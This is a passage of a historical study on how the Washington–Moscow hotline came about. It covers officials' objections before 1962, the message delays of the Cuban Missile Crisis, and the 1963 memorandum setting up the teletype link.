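The proposal had become harder to carry out. McGhee's telephone needed the consent of one man in Moscow and some engineering, whereas the treaty clause had to wait for general and complete disarmament because the Soviet side would not agree to it separately. The clause was also accompanied by a ban on joint manoeuvres, which would have stopped NATO's exercises.

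In Vienna, Khrushchev had urged Kennedy to merge the talks on a nuclear test ban with those on general disarmament. Kennedy replied that this would be a mistake, because fifteen years of discussing general disarmament had led nowhere. Ten months later, his government nevertheless put its proposal for communication between leaders into a general disarmament treaty. The clause did no harm there, and the Americans could have pursued a separate telephone link at the same time, but there is little sign that anyone senior did.

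The best evidence of this is Kennedy's press conference on 23 July 1962, a week after the Soviet amendments. A reporter asked whether he was making progress towards a direct telephone line to Khrushchev for emergencies, and he answered, "I have not done that, no" (Kennedy, 1962, *The President's News Conference*). He said the two governments already had communications and the trouble was disagreement: "We understand each other, but we differ."

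He had opened the same press conference by welcoming Telstar, the new satellite relaying part of it to Europe, and predicting that faster communications would make people on both sides of the ocean safer. Asked next about his talks with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, he said that the century's history showed how dangerous it was for governments to lose touch. His remedy was to see Dobrynin periodically, while Khrushchev saw the American ambassador in Moscow.

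Three months before the Cuban crisis, Kennedy apparently saw no urgent need for a direct line. The reporter had given him an easy chance to say that his government favoured better communication between leaders, as its treaty outline did, but he said that communication was not the problem. He may have been playing down the proposal to protect a negotiation, or he may have thought of the Geneva clause and an emergency telephone as separate matters.

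### What existed on the eve of the crisis

By early October 1962, two internal American papers and two negotiating texts had dealt with a link between the leaders, but they did not describe the same thing.

| | CIA memorandum, April 1961 | McGhee's memorandum, June 1961 | US treaty outline, April 1962 | Soviet amendments, July 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would be connected | Kennedy and Khrushchev | The two heads of government | Heads of government and the UN secretary-general | Heads of government and the UN secretary-general |
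| Means | Telephone | Telephone | Left open | Left open |
| Where the line would end | White House and Kremlin | State Department and the embassy in Moscow | Left open | Left open |
| Part of a disarmament treaty | No | No | Yes | Yes, and Moscow would not separate it |

The link also had supporters in office. Rusk, who had recommended it in 1961, was still secretary of state. McGhee had risen to under secretary for political affairs. Kohler, to whom McGhee had appealed, had just arrived in Moscow as ambassador. Thompson, whom McGhee had wanted to carry the proposal to Khrushchev, was back in Washington as an adviser on Soviet affairs. ACDA now had a staff whose regular work included measures of this kind. None of them had yet persuaded the president to treat the link as urgent.

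The evidence of the Soviet position consisted of Khrushchev's reported interest in 1960 and 1961, the CIA's guess that he would favour the idea, and the amendments of July 1962. Only the amendments were an official commitment, and they were conditional. They still suggest that Moscow had no objection in principle to its leader being quickly reachable.

Much of the practical work remained. Both American papers of 1961 assumed a telephone, and neither included a plan for interpreting the calls or keeping them secret, although the CIA's analysts had noticed both problems. Officials had not decided who would staff each end overnight, which countries the cable would cross, who would pay for it, or whether the line belonged in the White House or the State Department.

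## Why did officials resist a direct link before the crisis?

Supporters of a direct line wanted to prevent an unwanted war. When CIA analysts examined a telephone link between the White House and the Kremlin in April 1961, they gave more space to what else Khrushchev might do with it and who would resent it than to the case in favour. Most of their doubts were reasonable, but several were about using a telephone rather than about having a direct link.

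### Two versions of the CIA's memorandum

The draft is dated 17 April. Abbot Smith, the acting chairman of the Board of National Estimates, signed a revised version, which is dated 16 April in the scanned text but 18 April in the CIA's catalogue. The "16" is probably a misread "18", since a revision would have come after the draft.

The revision was quick, but it changed the argument as well as the wording.

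| Subject | Draft, 17 April | Issued version, probably 18 April |
|---|---|---|
| Main case for a link | Announcing one's own alert, then explaining a stray weapon | Explaining a stray weapon, then explaining an alert |
| What the president would say after an ambiguous warning | That he suspected an attack and was sending bombers into the air | That his alert was defensive |
| Value of reassurance | The other side would heavily discount it | Hard to make credible, but it might buy time for diplomacy |
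| Practical problems | Khrushchev probably had poorer communications when he was away from Moscow | Either leader might be unavailable; secrecy and interpretation were difficult too |
| Disarmament talks | Khrushchev might use the idea as a lever | Omitted |
| Remedies | State a limited purpose, consult NATO first, present the link as a military standby | Omitted |

The Board was less skeptical than the draft about whether a leader could believe what he heard over the link. According to the draft, a leader would expect to hear soothing words on the telephone from an enemy launching a surprise attack. The Board wrote only that such words could be used to deceive, and it added the hopeful point about diplomacy. But it also cut the suggestions for making the link more acceptable, leaving readers with a list of problems and very little advice on dealing with them.

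### Telling Khrushchev about an American alert

One passage that the Board removed from the CIA draft dealt with ambiguous warnings of an attack. The analysts saw no point in asking Khrushchev whether an attack was under way, because his answer would prove nothing. They thought the president should instead tell him what had aroused American suspicions and what the United States was about to do, including getting SAC's bombers airborne.

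If Khrushchev was attacking, he would learn that he had lost surprise, and he might call off the attack if he still could. If he wasn't, he would probably see the American alert as defensive when his forces noticed it, though he might then put them on alert too. That would be dangerous, but less dangerous than a president striking first because he had no other way to protect his bombers.

The first half of this plan works without trust, because a real attacker only has to believe that the president has seen him coming. The second half is weaker, because a president who was planning an attack would also call his alert a precaution. The Board may have reduced the plan to a general assurance of defensive intent for this reason, dropping the stronger first half as well, though neither version explains the change.

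The Board instead led with the case of a missile or bomber that had escaped control, in which a call would be much easier to believe. But the analysts thought such an accident unlikely, and a link useful only in that case would have been hard to present as urgent.

### Too little time to explain

Part of the objection about time was the difficulty of reaching the other leader. A telephone call requires both leaders to be near a telephone, with interpreters, at the same moment. A written message can arrive while the leader is asleep or travelling, as long as someone at the terminal is awake and knows where to take it. Each government would have to arrange that for itself, but it is an ordinary staffing problem.

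Typing a warning on a teletype would not in itself make it late. The first hotline teletypes ran at 66 words a minute, according to *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers*, a US Army War College study (Thacher, 1990), so a forty-word warning about a runaway missile would take about 36 seconds to send. Translation and delivery would take longer, and even a few minutes matter when a missile is half an hour from its target.

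Text also dealt with the two problems that the Board had added. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* explains that engineers in the early 1960s could encrypt teletype securely but could hardly make voice encryption strong enough for conversations between heads of government. A translator can check a doubtful phrase on a printed page, and the leader can show the page to his advisers before he answers. Simon and Simon also list emotional outbursts and awkward phrasing among the dangers of a call. Kennedy came to share this worry. In April 1963, *Time* reported that he felt a few heated words on the telephone might lead to war.

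The other problem was that a leader might have nothing useful to say. If a movement of American aircraft alarmed Moscow, the president might not know why the aircraft had moved. Until his commanders told him, he could offer only general assurances of peace. Better equipment between the capitals would not solve this problem. It also would not help the recipient tell an honest message from a deceitful one, because that depends on what the recipient can check.

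### Questions a leader would not want to answer

The analysts' most serious political objection was about bluffing. In a crisis, they wrote, governments often keep their ultimate intentions vague so that the opponent will not push his luck to the limit. Neither side would give up this vagueness while they mistrusted each other so deeply. With a direct link, one leader could demand a clarification that the other did not want to give, which might increase misunderstanding.

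An example occurred the week they wrote, although they did not mention it. On 17 April, Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs while Washington publicly denied that it was behind them. With a direct telephone line, Khrushchev could have rung Kennedy that morning and asked whether the denial was true. Kennedy would have had to admit American involvement, lie or refuse to answer, and a lie would have made him harder to believe if he later rang to warn of a stray missile.

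Such a question is easier to handle in text, because a leader can take an hour to answer or reply with a statement about something else. But he cannot avoid the question entirely, and on a link meant for emergencies the other side may read a great deal into a delay. No design could fully meet this objection, because it comes from a conflict of interest between the two governments.

Still, this objection weakens the case for a link less than it seems to. An ambassador could put the same question to a foreign minister, though more slowly. Leaders also want to make some of their intentions unmistakable. After Vienna, Kennedy told congressional leaders that Khrushchev had come wanting "to know whether we would fight" over Berlin, according to the notes in the State Department volume. On Berlin, at least, Kennedy's difficulty was getting Khrushchev to believe him.

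### How Khrushchev might use the line

Both versions predicted that Khrushchev would be tempted to use the telephone for more than emergencies. The draft expected "summit-like conversations", which the Board's version called political conversations. He might also call whenever an American RB-47 reconnaissance aircraft flew near the Soviet Union or SAC held a large bomber exercise, until the Americans cut back these activities to stop the calls.

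An obvious solution was to reserve the link for emergencies. According to the draft, stating a limited purpose from the outset would only partly solve Washington's problem. That was right, because the caller decides what counts as an emergency. The American paper of December 1962, in the extract on Atomic Archive, nevertheless relied on such a rule.

The switch to text probably helped more than the rule. Khrushchev could hardly hold a summit by teletype, and a president who received a written complaint about an RB-47 could pass it to the State Department. The analysts also treated a use close to the link's purpose as an abuse. If a big SAC exercise truly frightened the Soviet leadership, Washington should have wanted Khrushchev to ask about it. Repeated calls would be a nuisance, but the first might be important. Simon and Simon have since found that Moscow did use the hotline in 1967 to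 threaten as well as to reassure.

The Board cut a more accurate prediction from the draft, that Khrushchev might use the idea of a link as leverage in disarmament talks. Moscow did something similar in July 1962, when it would not separate the communications clause from the rest of its disarmament programme. If the warning had stayed in the memorandum, someone might have argued for keeping the link out of the American treaty outline that spring.

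### Suspicion among allies and in China

The analysts expected trouble from Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, and Charles de Gaulle, the French president. Both would fear that Washington and Moscow would settle NATO matters between themselves. De Gaulle would also dislike the link because it would dramatically confirm that the United States and the Soviet Union outranked France.

According to the draft, Washington could probably avoid a serious reaction by consulting NATO first. It could describe the link as a "military emergency standby arrangement", in keeping with its existing policy of holding nuclear weapons under secure control. Some allies would probably even like the idea. This advice was practical and would have taken little effort to follow. On 5 June 1961, the day after the Vienna summit, Rusk briefed NATO's council and de Gaulle in Paris while Kohler briefed Adenauer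 in Bonn, and they could have explained a telephone line at the same time.

Even if Washington consulted its allies about installing the link, it might not consult them when using it. In a fast-moving crisis, a president who asked Bonn and Paris about every message would lose the speed that justified the link. De Gaulle's complaint about rank was even harder to meet, since the line would join only two capitals. The allies had reasons to complain, but they also had at least as much to lose as the Americans from a nuclear war started by mistake.

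The analysts expected a direct line between Moscow and Washington to worsen Khrushchev's quarrel with Mao Zedong. Intelligence from 1959 and 1960 showed that Khrushchev's high-level dealings with the Americans were already a major cause of the quarrel, and the analysts doubted that even Khrushchev and Mao had a direct line to each other. They did not say whether a worse quarrel would be bad for the United States. The risk was mainly a reason for Khrushchev to hesitate, and American designers could do nothing about it.

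### Diplomats, generals and the John Birch Society

Later accounts describe cruder resistance. Thacher reports that State Department officials feared the president would talk to the Soviet leader behind their backs, and that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, warned of Russian tricks. The John Birch Society, a fiercely anti-communist organization, ran a letter-writing campaign against the link. Thousands of *Parade* readers had written in support of Gorkin.

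The evidence for this opposition is weak. Thacher takes all three reports from a single page of a 1985 book by the negotiation specialist William Ury, gives no dates and does not name the chairman. His chronology is also questionable. He writes that Schelling's idea reached Gerard Smith through a colleague in 1961, while Smith was head of the State Department's planners, but Smith left that post that January. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* gives much the same account of the diplomats and the military, but qualifies it with "reportedly".

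Not everyone in the State Department can have resisted the link, since Rusk approved the telephone and McGhee wanted it urgently, but resistance from others is plausible. McGhee's plan put the American end of the line in the department's own building, which would have done much to reassure colleagues who feared that the president would bypass them. Their fear came partly from professional jealousy, but it also had some substance. A president alone on the telephone might promise something without realizing it, and his officials would have to rely on his memory of what he had said. A written exchange leaves a record on both sides, and specialists can help to draft it.

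The chairman's warning, if he gave it, was a shorter version of the CIA's point about deception. The best protection was a rule that no message from Moscow, however friendly, should by itself lead the Americans to lower their guard. That rule would limit what the link could achieve, but also the harm a Soviet trick could do.

### Kennedy's own objection

When a reporter asked about the telephone at a press conference on 23 July 1962, Kennedy answered that communications were not the problem. His objection was simpler than the others and more damaging, since nobody could install the link without him. The reporter had good reason to expect a more favorable answer. Thacher quotes Kennedy, without giving a date, as having told Gorkin's campaign that it was "vitally important that we have some method of instant communications" with the Soviet Union.

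Accounts of the press conference disagree on how Kennedy ended his answer. *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev*, which is based on press reports, ends it with "If we could understand each other, it would be different." That would almost be an argument for a link. In the official transcript, he says that the two governments did understand each other but differed. The transcript is the better evidence, and it fits the rest of his answer.

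The press account also mentions that the State Department had no direct line to the embassy in Moscow. It relied on commercial cable and radio and rarely telephoned. An official explained that anybody could listen in on a telephone call, "but cables can be sent in code." He meant this as a reason to do without a telephone, though it was equally a reason to build a direct line for coded text. Nobody seems to have made that argument publicly that summer.

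Kennedy's answer was sound as far as Berlin was concerned, and that was the dispute uppermost in his mind. Earlier in the same press conference he had said that talks on Berlin were making no progress because the two sides held very different views, and faster messages would not have changed those views. He also said only that communications were not the problem "at the present time". But supporters of the link wanted it for the hours after something had gone wrong, when a periodic talk with Dobrynin would be too slow, and had never offered it as a way to settle Berlin.

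He also misjudged how well the two governments understood each other. Khrushchev had already decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba and was hiding the plan even from Dobrynin, so a telephone would not have revealed it.

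## What went wrong with communication during the Cuban Missile Crisis?

For the first six days of the crisis, Kennedy did not want to communicate with Khrushchev. He learned of the missiles on 16 October 1962 and kept the discovery secret while he and a small group of advisers, known as the ExComm, decided what to do. Bohlen urged him to write to Khrushchev privately before using force. According to Mullins (2013), in *Embassy Moscow*, this failed because Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, thought Khrushchev would outmanoeuvre anyone who wrote such a letter. The American embassy in Moscow heard nothing until 21 October. Khrushchev was no more open. On 16 October he assured Kohler that a port the Soviets were building in Cuba was only for fishing.

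On the evening of 22 October, Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, which he called a quarantine. American diplomats delivered his letter to Khrushchev in both capitals an hour before the speech, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*. The ordinary channels worked well for this because the Americans could prepare the delivery in advance, but they worked much less well once each leader was waiting for the other's answer.

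### The messages of 26 to 28 October

On Friday 26 October, Khrushchev sent a long, emotional letter saying that there would be no need for Soviet military specialists in Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The embassy in Moscow translated the letter and cabled it to Washington in sections.

Khrushchev's second message, on Saturday, was harsher. He also wanted the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey, and he had the message read out on Radio Moscow. Kennedy replied that evening, accepting roughly the terms of the first letter and saying almost nothing about the second. On Sunday morning Khrushchev announced on the radio that he would dismantle the missiles in Cuba and take them home.

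All times below are Washington time. Moscow was seven hours ahead until Washington's clocks went back early on 28 October, and eight hours ahead after that. The time when the first letter went to the White House comes from a note printed with Khrushchev's *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). The other times come from the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath* and a chronology by Chang and Kornbluh (1998).

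| Message | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev's letter, 26 October | 9:43 a.m.: a messenger brings it to the US embassy in Moscow | 6 p.m.: first section reaches the State Department. 9 p.m.: last section. 9:15 p.m.: White House |
| Khrushchev's second message, 27 October | 10 a.m.: Radio Moscow broadcasts it, and the embassy gets the Russian text | During the ExComm's 10 a.m. meeting: Kennedy reads out the first part. 11:03 a.m.: full text |
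| Kennedy's reply, 27 October | 8:05 p.m.: the State Department cables it to Moscow | The same evening: the Soviet embassy in Washington and the press have the text |
| Khrushchev's acceptance, 28 October | 9 a.m.: Radio Moscow broadcasts it | By 11 a.m.: the ExComm has the full text |

Kennedy's staff gave his reply to the press to avoid delays, according to Chang and Kornbluh. Khrushchev broadcast his acceptance, which shows how much time this method could save. The White House released Kennedy's answer to the acceptance at 4:35 on Sunday afternoon. In that answer, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy (1962) explained that he was replying to the broadcast because the official text had not yet reached him.

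### Seven hours or twelve?

Accounts of the delay differ partly because writers measure different things. *Time* reported in April 1963 that some exchanges had taken as long as seven hours, but did not say which ones or from what point they were timed. Chang and Kornbluh's figure of "some twelve hours" covers Khrushchev's first letter, from its delivery to the embassy until its last section arrived in Washington. They seem to have assumed that Moscow was already eight hours ahead of Washington. With the correct time difference, the letter took 11 hours and 17 minutes.

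Maranzani (2013), in *In Case of Emergency*, says that receiving and translating the same letter took more than 12 hours. She adds that a second message had arrived by then, but Radio Moscow did not broadcast it until 13 hours after the last section of the first letter reached Washington.

The embassy's cable is marked 7 p.m. Moscow time, a little over two hours after the letter arrived. The first section took another six hours to reach Washington, and the last took nine. Most of the delay therefore came after the translators had finished at least part of their work. Seven hours would be a fair figure for transmission alone, though *Time* may have meant another message.

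The 1963 hotline's teletype could have sent this letter of about 3,000 words in 45 minutes. With another two hours for translation, Kennedy could have read it at about 12:30 on Friday afternoon instead of after nine in the evening.

Delivery took only about a third of the roughly 34 hours between Khrushchev's letter and Kennedy's reply. The letter was at the White House for nearly 23 of those hours.

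### Ways around the embassies

The Soviet embassy in Washington depended on commercial telegraph companies, just as the State Department did. Dobrynin recalled in his memoirs that when he had an urgent coded message for Moscow, his embassy telephoned Western Union, which sent a messenger on a bicycle to collect it.

The most important improvised channel was between the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, and Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother. They met on the evening of 23 October and again at the Justice Department at 7:45 p.m. on 27 October, when Kennedy said that the United States needed a commitment by the next day to remove the Soviet missiles in Cuba. He also told Dobrynin that the American missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months, although there could be no formal deal. In *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, the ambassador reported that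 Kennedy had given him the number of a direct telephone line to the White House. This gave him something like a hotline to Washington, but he still had to cable Moscow.

Besides being fast, the channel between Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin let the Americans promise to remove their missiles from Turkey without writing it down. They were willing to make the promise only on that condition. When Dobrynin brought a letter on 29 October that set out the arrangement, Kennedy made him take it back the next day. A teletype link would have been a poor way to make this promise because it produces a written record.

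Journalists carried messages too. On 26 October John Scali of ABC News had lunch with Aleksandr Fomin, the senior KGB officer at the Soviet embassy. Scali reported that Fomin had suggested removing the missiles under United Nations supervision in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. American officials assumed that Moscow had sent Fomin, and they used this offer to interpret the vaguer letter that arrived from Khrushchev that evening. But Soviet sources later indicated that Moscow had not authorized the offer, and Fomin said in 1989 that the idea had come from Scali, who denied it.

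When the tougher demand arrived on Saturday, Scali accused Fomin of a double cross. Fomin blamed "poor communications", saying that Khrushchev had drafted the new message before learning of the favourable American response. This may have been true, but Fomin also had good reason to find an excuse.

When leaders rarely hear from each other directly, it is easy to mistake a newspaper column for an official message. On 25 October, the columnist Walter Lippmann proposed trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, and many people in both countries wrongly took this for a hint from the White House. The Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, made a similar assumption about the American press in general. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (1962), he described reports about the missile sites as following "instructions from above".

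Kennedy could telephone his British ally, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan, without an interpreter, but this had problems too. The American record of his call to Macmillan on 26 October marks Macmillan's words as garbled or unintelligible in ten places.

### Did the delay make the crisis more dangerous?

Miller sets out the usual argument that slow, confused messages made escalation more likely even though both leaders wanted to avoid it. The best evidence for it is the gap between Khrushchev's conciliatory letter and his next message, which demanded more. On the night of 24 October, Kennedy had answered a hostile letter from Khrushchev within three hours of hearing it read. If the conciliatory letter had reached him by early Friday afternoon, he might have replied that evening, well before Khrushchev made the new demand. The crisis might then have ended before Saturday, its most dangerous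 day.

Slow transmission was not the only cause of delay. When the ExComm met at ten on Friday night to discuss Khrushchev's letter, it asked for further analysis and did not send a reply. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, argue that slow diplomatic channels forced Khrushchev to broadcast his reply on 27 October. He may also have had his own reasons for changing his terms and making them public. CIA analysts thought that he had come to expect early American action against the missile sites and had published the new demand to create pressure against it.

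A fast message does not oblige the recipient to answer fast, which weakens the view that slow communication helped by giving the leaders time to think. On Saturday, the broadcast proposing the Turkish trade reached Kennedy within about an hour, but he took most of the day to respond. His advisers argued for hours over whether to reject the trade, and the State Department drafted a flat refusal. By evening Kennedy had settled on a much better answer, a public reply to the first letter and a private assurance about Turkey. Still, a leader might feel more pressure to answer quickly if he knew that the other was waiting at the end of a private line.

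Ambiguity may have helped resolve the crisis more than slow communication did. Miller notes that a leader sometimes needs ambiguity to back down without losing face. With a direct link, Kennedy might have asked Khrushchev which of his two offers stood. Khrushchev would probably have insisted that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, and Kennedy would have found it harder to answer the first letter as though the second hardly mattered.

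Some messages were misleading, and faster delivery would not have fixed that. On 24 October Khrushchev sent a defiant letter about the blockade, and Kennedy concluded that the Soviet ships were coming through. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) reports that Khrushchev had ordered the ships to turn back before he sent the letter, and that they turned more than 500 nautical miles from the quarantine line. That morning the ExComm had believed two ships were within a few miles of the line. Some of that confusion arose inside the American government because the Navy's latest sightings took hours to reach the White House, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*.

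### Which dangers could a link have reduced?

A direct link would have been most useful for telling the Soviets where the blockade was. On Saturday morning Under Secretary of State George Ball pointed out that they did not know how far the quarantine zone extended. The Soviet tanker *Grozny* was about 600 miles away and still coming. Kennedy asked U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, to give the Soviets in New York the zone's location, but the Soviet representative refused to accept the information. The Americans could have sent the coordinates to the Kremlin by teletype in under a minute.

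An American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia that morning because of a navigational error. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. The American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, according to Blanton's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*. This was close to the kind of accident Schelling had worried about, and a prompt explanation over a link might also have helped here. But the plane was probably out of Soviet airspace before anyone could have written one, and the pilots would have had to decide by themselves whether to fire.

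Kennedy decided to say nothing in public about the plane unless the Soviets did. The next day, Khrushchev (1962) complained in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* that Moscow could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy explained the error and expressed regret only after receiving this complaint.

Around noon on Saturday, a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Soviet commanders on the island had made the decision themselves, but the ExComm assumed that the Kremlin had ordered the attack as an escalation. The ExComm had agreed four days earlier to destroy the missile site responsible if this happened, and it was mostly Kennedy's restraint that prevented a strike. Khrushchev could have used a direct link to correct the mistake, if he had known the facts and been willing to admit them. Admitting them would have been awkward, because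 he had promised in his broadcast that morning that the missiles in Cuba could not be used accidentally, since Soviet officers controlled them. Kennedy had a draft message to Khrushchev about the plane that night but did not approve it.

A direct link between the leaders would have done little about other dangers. American ships were using small explosive charges against Soviet submarines without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. A submerged captain who thought he was under attack could not have waited for Moscow to consult Washington. On 24 October General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, decided on his own authority to send messages about his bombers' readiness uncoded so that the Soviets would hear them. A line to Washington also could not have improved Khrushchev's communication with Fidel Castro. Khrushchev understood a cable from Castro as a request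 for a nuclear first strike on the United States, but Castro later said that it had been mistranslated and that he had meant a response to an invasion.

The delay in messages between the two leaders was a serious weakness, but it was not the main danger of that week. A hotline would not have given either leader more control over his own forces.

### What the participants said about communication

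At first, Kennedy seems to have worried more about losing control than about slow cables. In his letter of 28 October, he wrote that he and Khrushchev had both recognized events were close to becoming unmanageable. He emphasized delay more the following June, when he defended the hotline at American University.

On 26 October, Khrushchev complained that exchanging opinions "at such a distance, even in the form of secret letters" would add little to what the two sides had already said. He did not complain about how long the letters took. Kohler later wrote that his staff had handled a dozen major messages in a week and had no time to think about sitting in the middle of "United States target No. 1".

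Kennedy's advisers were already looking for improvements before the crisis ended. On 23 October Kennedy set up a subcommittee on communications, which was soon working with the Defense Communications Agency on worldwide problems. Three days later, another ExComm subcommittee produced a paper listing subjects for possible negotiations with Moscow. Its safeguards against miscalculation included exchanges of military observers and "direct communication facilities" between the two countries' command centres. Bundy, the national security adviser, had requested the paper on 24 October, two days before Khrushchev sent the long letter that was slow to reach Washington, so that delay cannot have prompted the request.

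## How did the proposal become a working link by August 1963?

On 12 December 1962, six weeks after the Cuban crisis ended, the American delegation in Geneva gave the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee a working paper on reducing the risk of war "through accident, miscalculation, or failure of communication". The following June, Senator Hubert Humphrey, who had chaired the disarmament subcommittee, had the full text printed in the Congressional Record (1963), the official transcript of Congress.

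The drafters began with the risk that a government readying its forces as a precaution may underestimate how threatening this looks to another government, which may then feel that it has to act. The United States had already tried to lower the risk of war on its own, with weapons designed not to explode by accident and forces that could wait for confirmation before responding. But the drafters saw limits to what any country could do alone, so they proposed six joint measures, the fifth of which was the direct link.

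### The six measures and what became of them

| Measure | What the Americans proposed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notification | Written notice, about a week ahead for major activities, of large troop movements near frontiers, big naval manoeuvres, unusual mass flights and unusual numbers of long-range missile launches | No agreement in 1963. A US–Soviet agreement of 1971 covered some missile launches, and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 covered large manoeuvres in Europe |
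| Observation posts | Small foreign teams at major ports, railway junctions, road crossings and possibly airfields | No agreement |
| Additional observation | Aircraft, mobile ground teams and overlapping radars | No agreement in 1963. The Treaty on Open Skies of 1992 allowed observation flights |
| Military missions | A senior officer and a small staff at the other side's central military headquarters | No agreement |
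| Communications in military emergencies | A direct link, preferably by teletype | The hotline, agreed in June 1963 |
| International Commission on Reduction of the Risk of War | A small group of technical and military experts to study risks and suggest remedies | Governments never set it up. The US–Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987 took on a little of its work |

According to Miller, the 1971 agreement made the hotline the channel for notices of missile launches and other activities that the other side might misunderstand. The hotline, the one measure the two governments adopted in 1963, therefore helped them carry out part of another measure. The 1987 centres were working-level offices in the two capitals that exchanged information around the clock, not an international panel of experts.

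In May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed permanent control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to guard against surprise attack, according to *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965). Western leaders replied that fixed posts were not enough. By 1962 the Americans wanted observation posts in almost the same places, and Soviet negotiators were complaining that Washington's measures against accidental war were a way to legalize spying.

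When the two governments signed the hotline agreement, the White House said it hoped "more encompassing measures" would follow. That August, the governments signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Charles Stelle, the chief American delegate, then reopened discussion of the remaining measures in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, where he called the link and the treaty "initial breakthroughs". In 1984, in a passage that Miller quotes, Schelling wrote that he and others had thought of the hotline as the first of many preparations for calming a crisis, but that few more had followed.

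### Separating the link from disarmament

All six measures had already appeared in the American treaty outline of April 1962, and the State Department was then content to leave them in that outline. Humphrey had introduced a resolution asking American representatives at the United Nations to seek a Soviet report on precautions against accidental war. The department replied on 26 April 1962 that getting Moscow to accept the measures in the American disarmament plan offered the best chance of progress.

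The December paper added much practical detail and, more importantly, changed the terms of the offer. Governments could now adopt the measures before any disarmament began, either together or one at a time, so Moscow could accept one without conceding anything on the other five. Governments could start with "as much or as little as may be agreed" and add to it as they gained experience.

In a 20 December speech in Pittsburgh that Humphrey also had printed, William Foster, the director of ACDA, said that the Soviet Union had shown "a notable lack of enthusiasm" for measures of this kind. Soviet negotiators maintained that the measures could wait for general disarmament and that adopting them early would only add to the danger. Foster thought private talks with the Soviets in Geneva were the most promising approach, and he noted that Moscow had sometimes reversed its position abruptly.

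On 5 April 1963, Semyon Tsarapkin, the chief Soviet delegate, told the conference that his government would accept a direct link "immediately, without waiting for general and complete disarmament".

Washington had not expected this. Miller takes the point from the memoir of Mason Willrich, an ACDA official who was well placed to know because he drafted the American delegation's instructions for the talks that followed, though he published the memoir 44 years later. The surprise is easy to understand. Test ban negotiations had stalled that winter over how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit Soviet territory to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or an underground explosion. Khrushchev offered two or three visits, Kennedy asked for eight to ten, and Moscow broke off informal talks on the subject on 31 January. In Geneva, Soviet delegates spent much of the spring attacking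 NATO's nuclear plans and the bases used by American missile submarines.

### Why Moscow accepted

The Soviet government's stated reasons were much the same as Washington's. *U.S. Cool To U.K. “Hot Line” Interest*, a N.Z. Press Association report of 9 April, describes both governments as agreeing that a link would guard against war by accident or miscalculation and reduce tension generally. Moscow had worried about accidental war for years. Foster recalled that in 1958 it had publicly complained that flights by nuclear-armed aircraft could start a conflict through miscalculation. In September 1961 it had told the United Nations that states might quickly agree on some simple steps to reduce the danger of war. The Soviet amendments of July 1962 endorsed better communication between leaders.

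The Soviet leaders already considered a link useful. They later became willing to accept it separately, for reasons that can only be inferred.

Willrich reports that American officials attributed the Soviet acceptance to the Cuban crisis. This is plausible, since Khrushchev had been forced to broadcast his most urgent messages on the radio. But the acceptance came more than five months after the crisis ended and almost four months after the American offer. If fear alone had moved the Soviet leaders, they might have answered sooner.

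The link was also the least intrusive of the main measures. Observation posts, military missions and inspection flights would all have brought foreign officers into the Soviet Union or its airspace. The link would not, and the American drafters were careful to state that it involved no exchange of personnel. This appealed strongly to a Soviet government that saw the other proposals as cover for espionage. It explains very well why Moscow chose the link, but doesn't account for the timing of that choice in April.

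The conference's schedule may have influenced the timing of Tsarapkin's announcement, though this is a guess based on the dates. That week, the delegates were drafting a report to the United Nations that recorded no progress at all on a test ban, general disarmament or any lesser measure. Tsarapkin was soon describing the agreement in principle on a hotline as the only positive achievement of the year-old conference. A small concession would have let the Soviet Union take some credit for that achievement.

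Whatever the reason, the decision came without a general improvement in relations at Geneva. On 26 April, when the American delegate first spoke of a possible agreement on the link, his Soviet counterpart made what Clemens and Griffiths call "a blistering attack on the Western powers". Three days later the Soviet delegate called the test ban debate a sheer waste of time. Humphrey credited the "fruitful atmosphere" of the conference with helping the hotline, which is hard to reconcile with these exchanges. The conference probably helped more by giving Stelle and Tsarapkin, its two co-chairmen, a regular reason to meet in private.

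### Eleven weeks of talks

They met to discuss the link at the American delegation's headquarters on 9 April. One of the first political questions was whether other countries could join. A British spokesman said that his government would like to take part "at an appropriate time", but did not say when that would be. The Americans were unenthusiastic. If Britain joined, other countries that claimed great-power status would ask to join too, above all France, which was boycotting the conference. The "hot line" might then become a "hot network" and lose much of its value.

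Only the two governments took part in the negotiation, although the cable would run through London. They left the technical details to telecommunications experts, and on 20 June Stelle and Tsarapkin signed the memorandum.

### What the two governments agreed

The *Memorandum of Understanding* sets out general duties to keep the link working and deliver messages promptly. Almost everything else is in its annex, which has seven numbered paragraphs, mostly about equipment.

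Messages between the leaders would travel over a telegraph cable circuit from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. The circuit was duplex, so both ends could transmit at the same time. The operators would coordinate their work over a second circuit, by radio through Tangier in Morocco. If the cable failed, they would switch the leaders' messages to the radio, and both terminals had to be equipped to do this quickly. The two sides could add another cable circuit later if experience showed they needed one.

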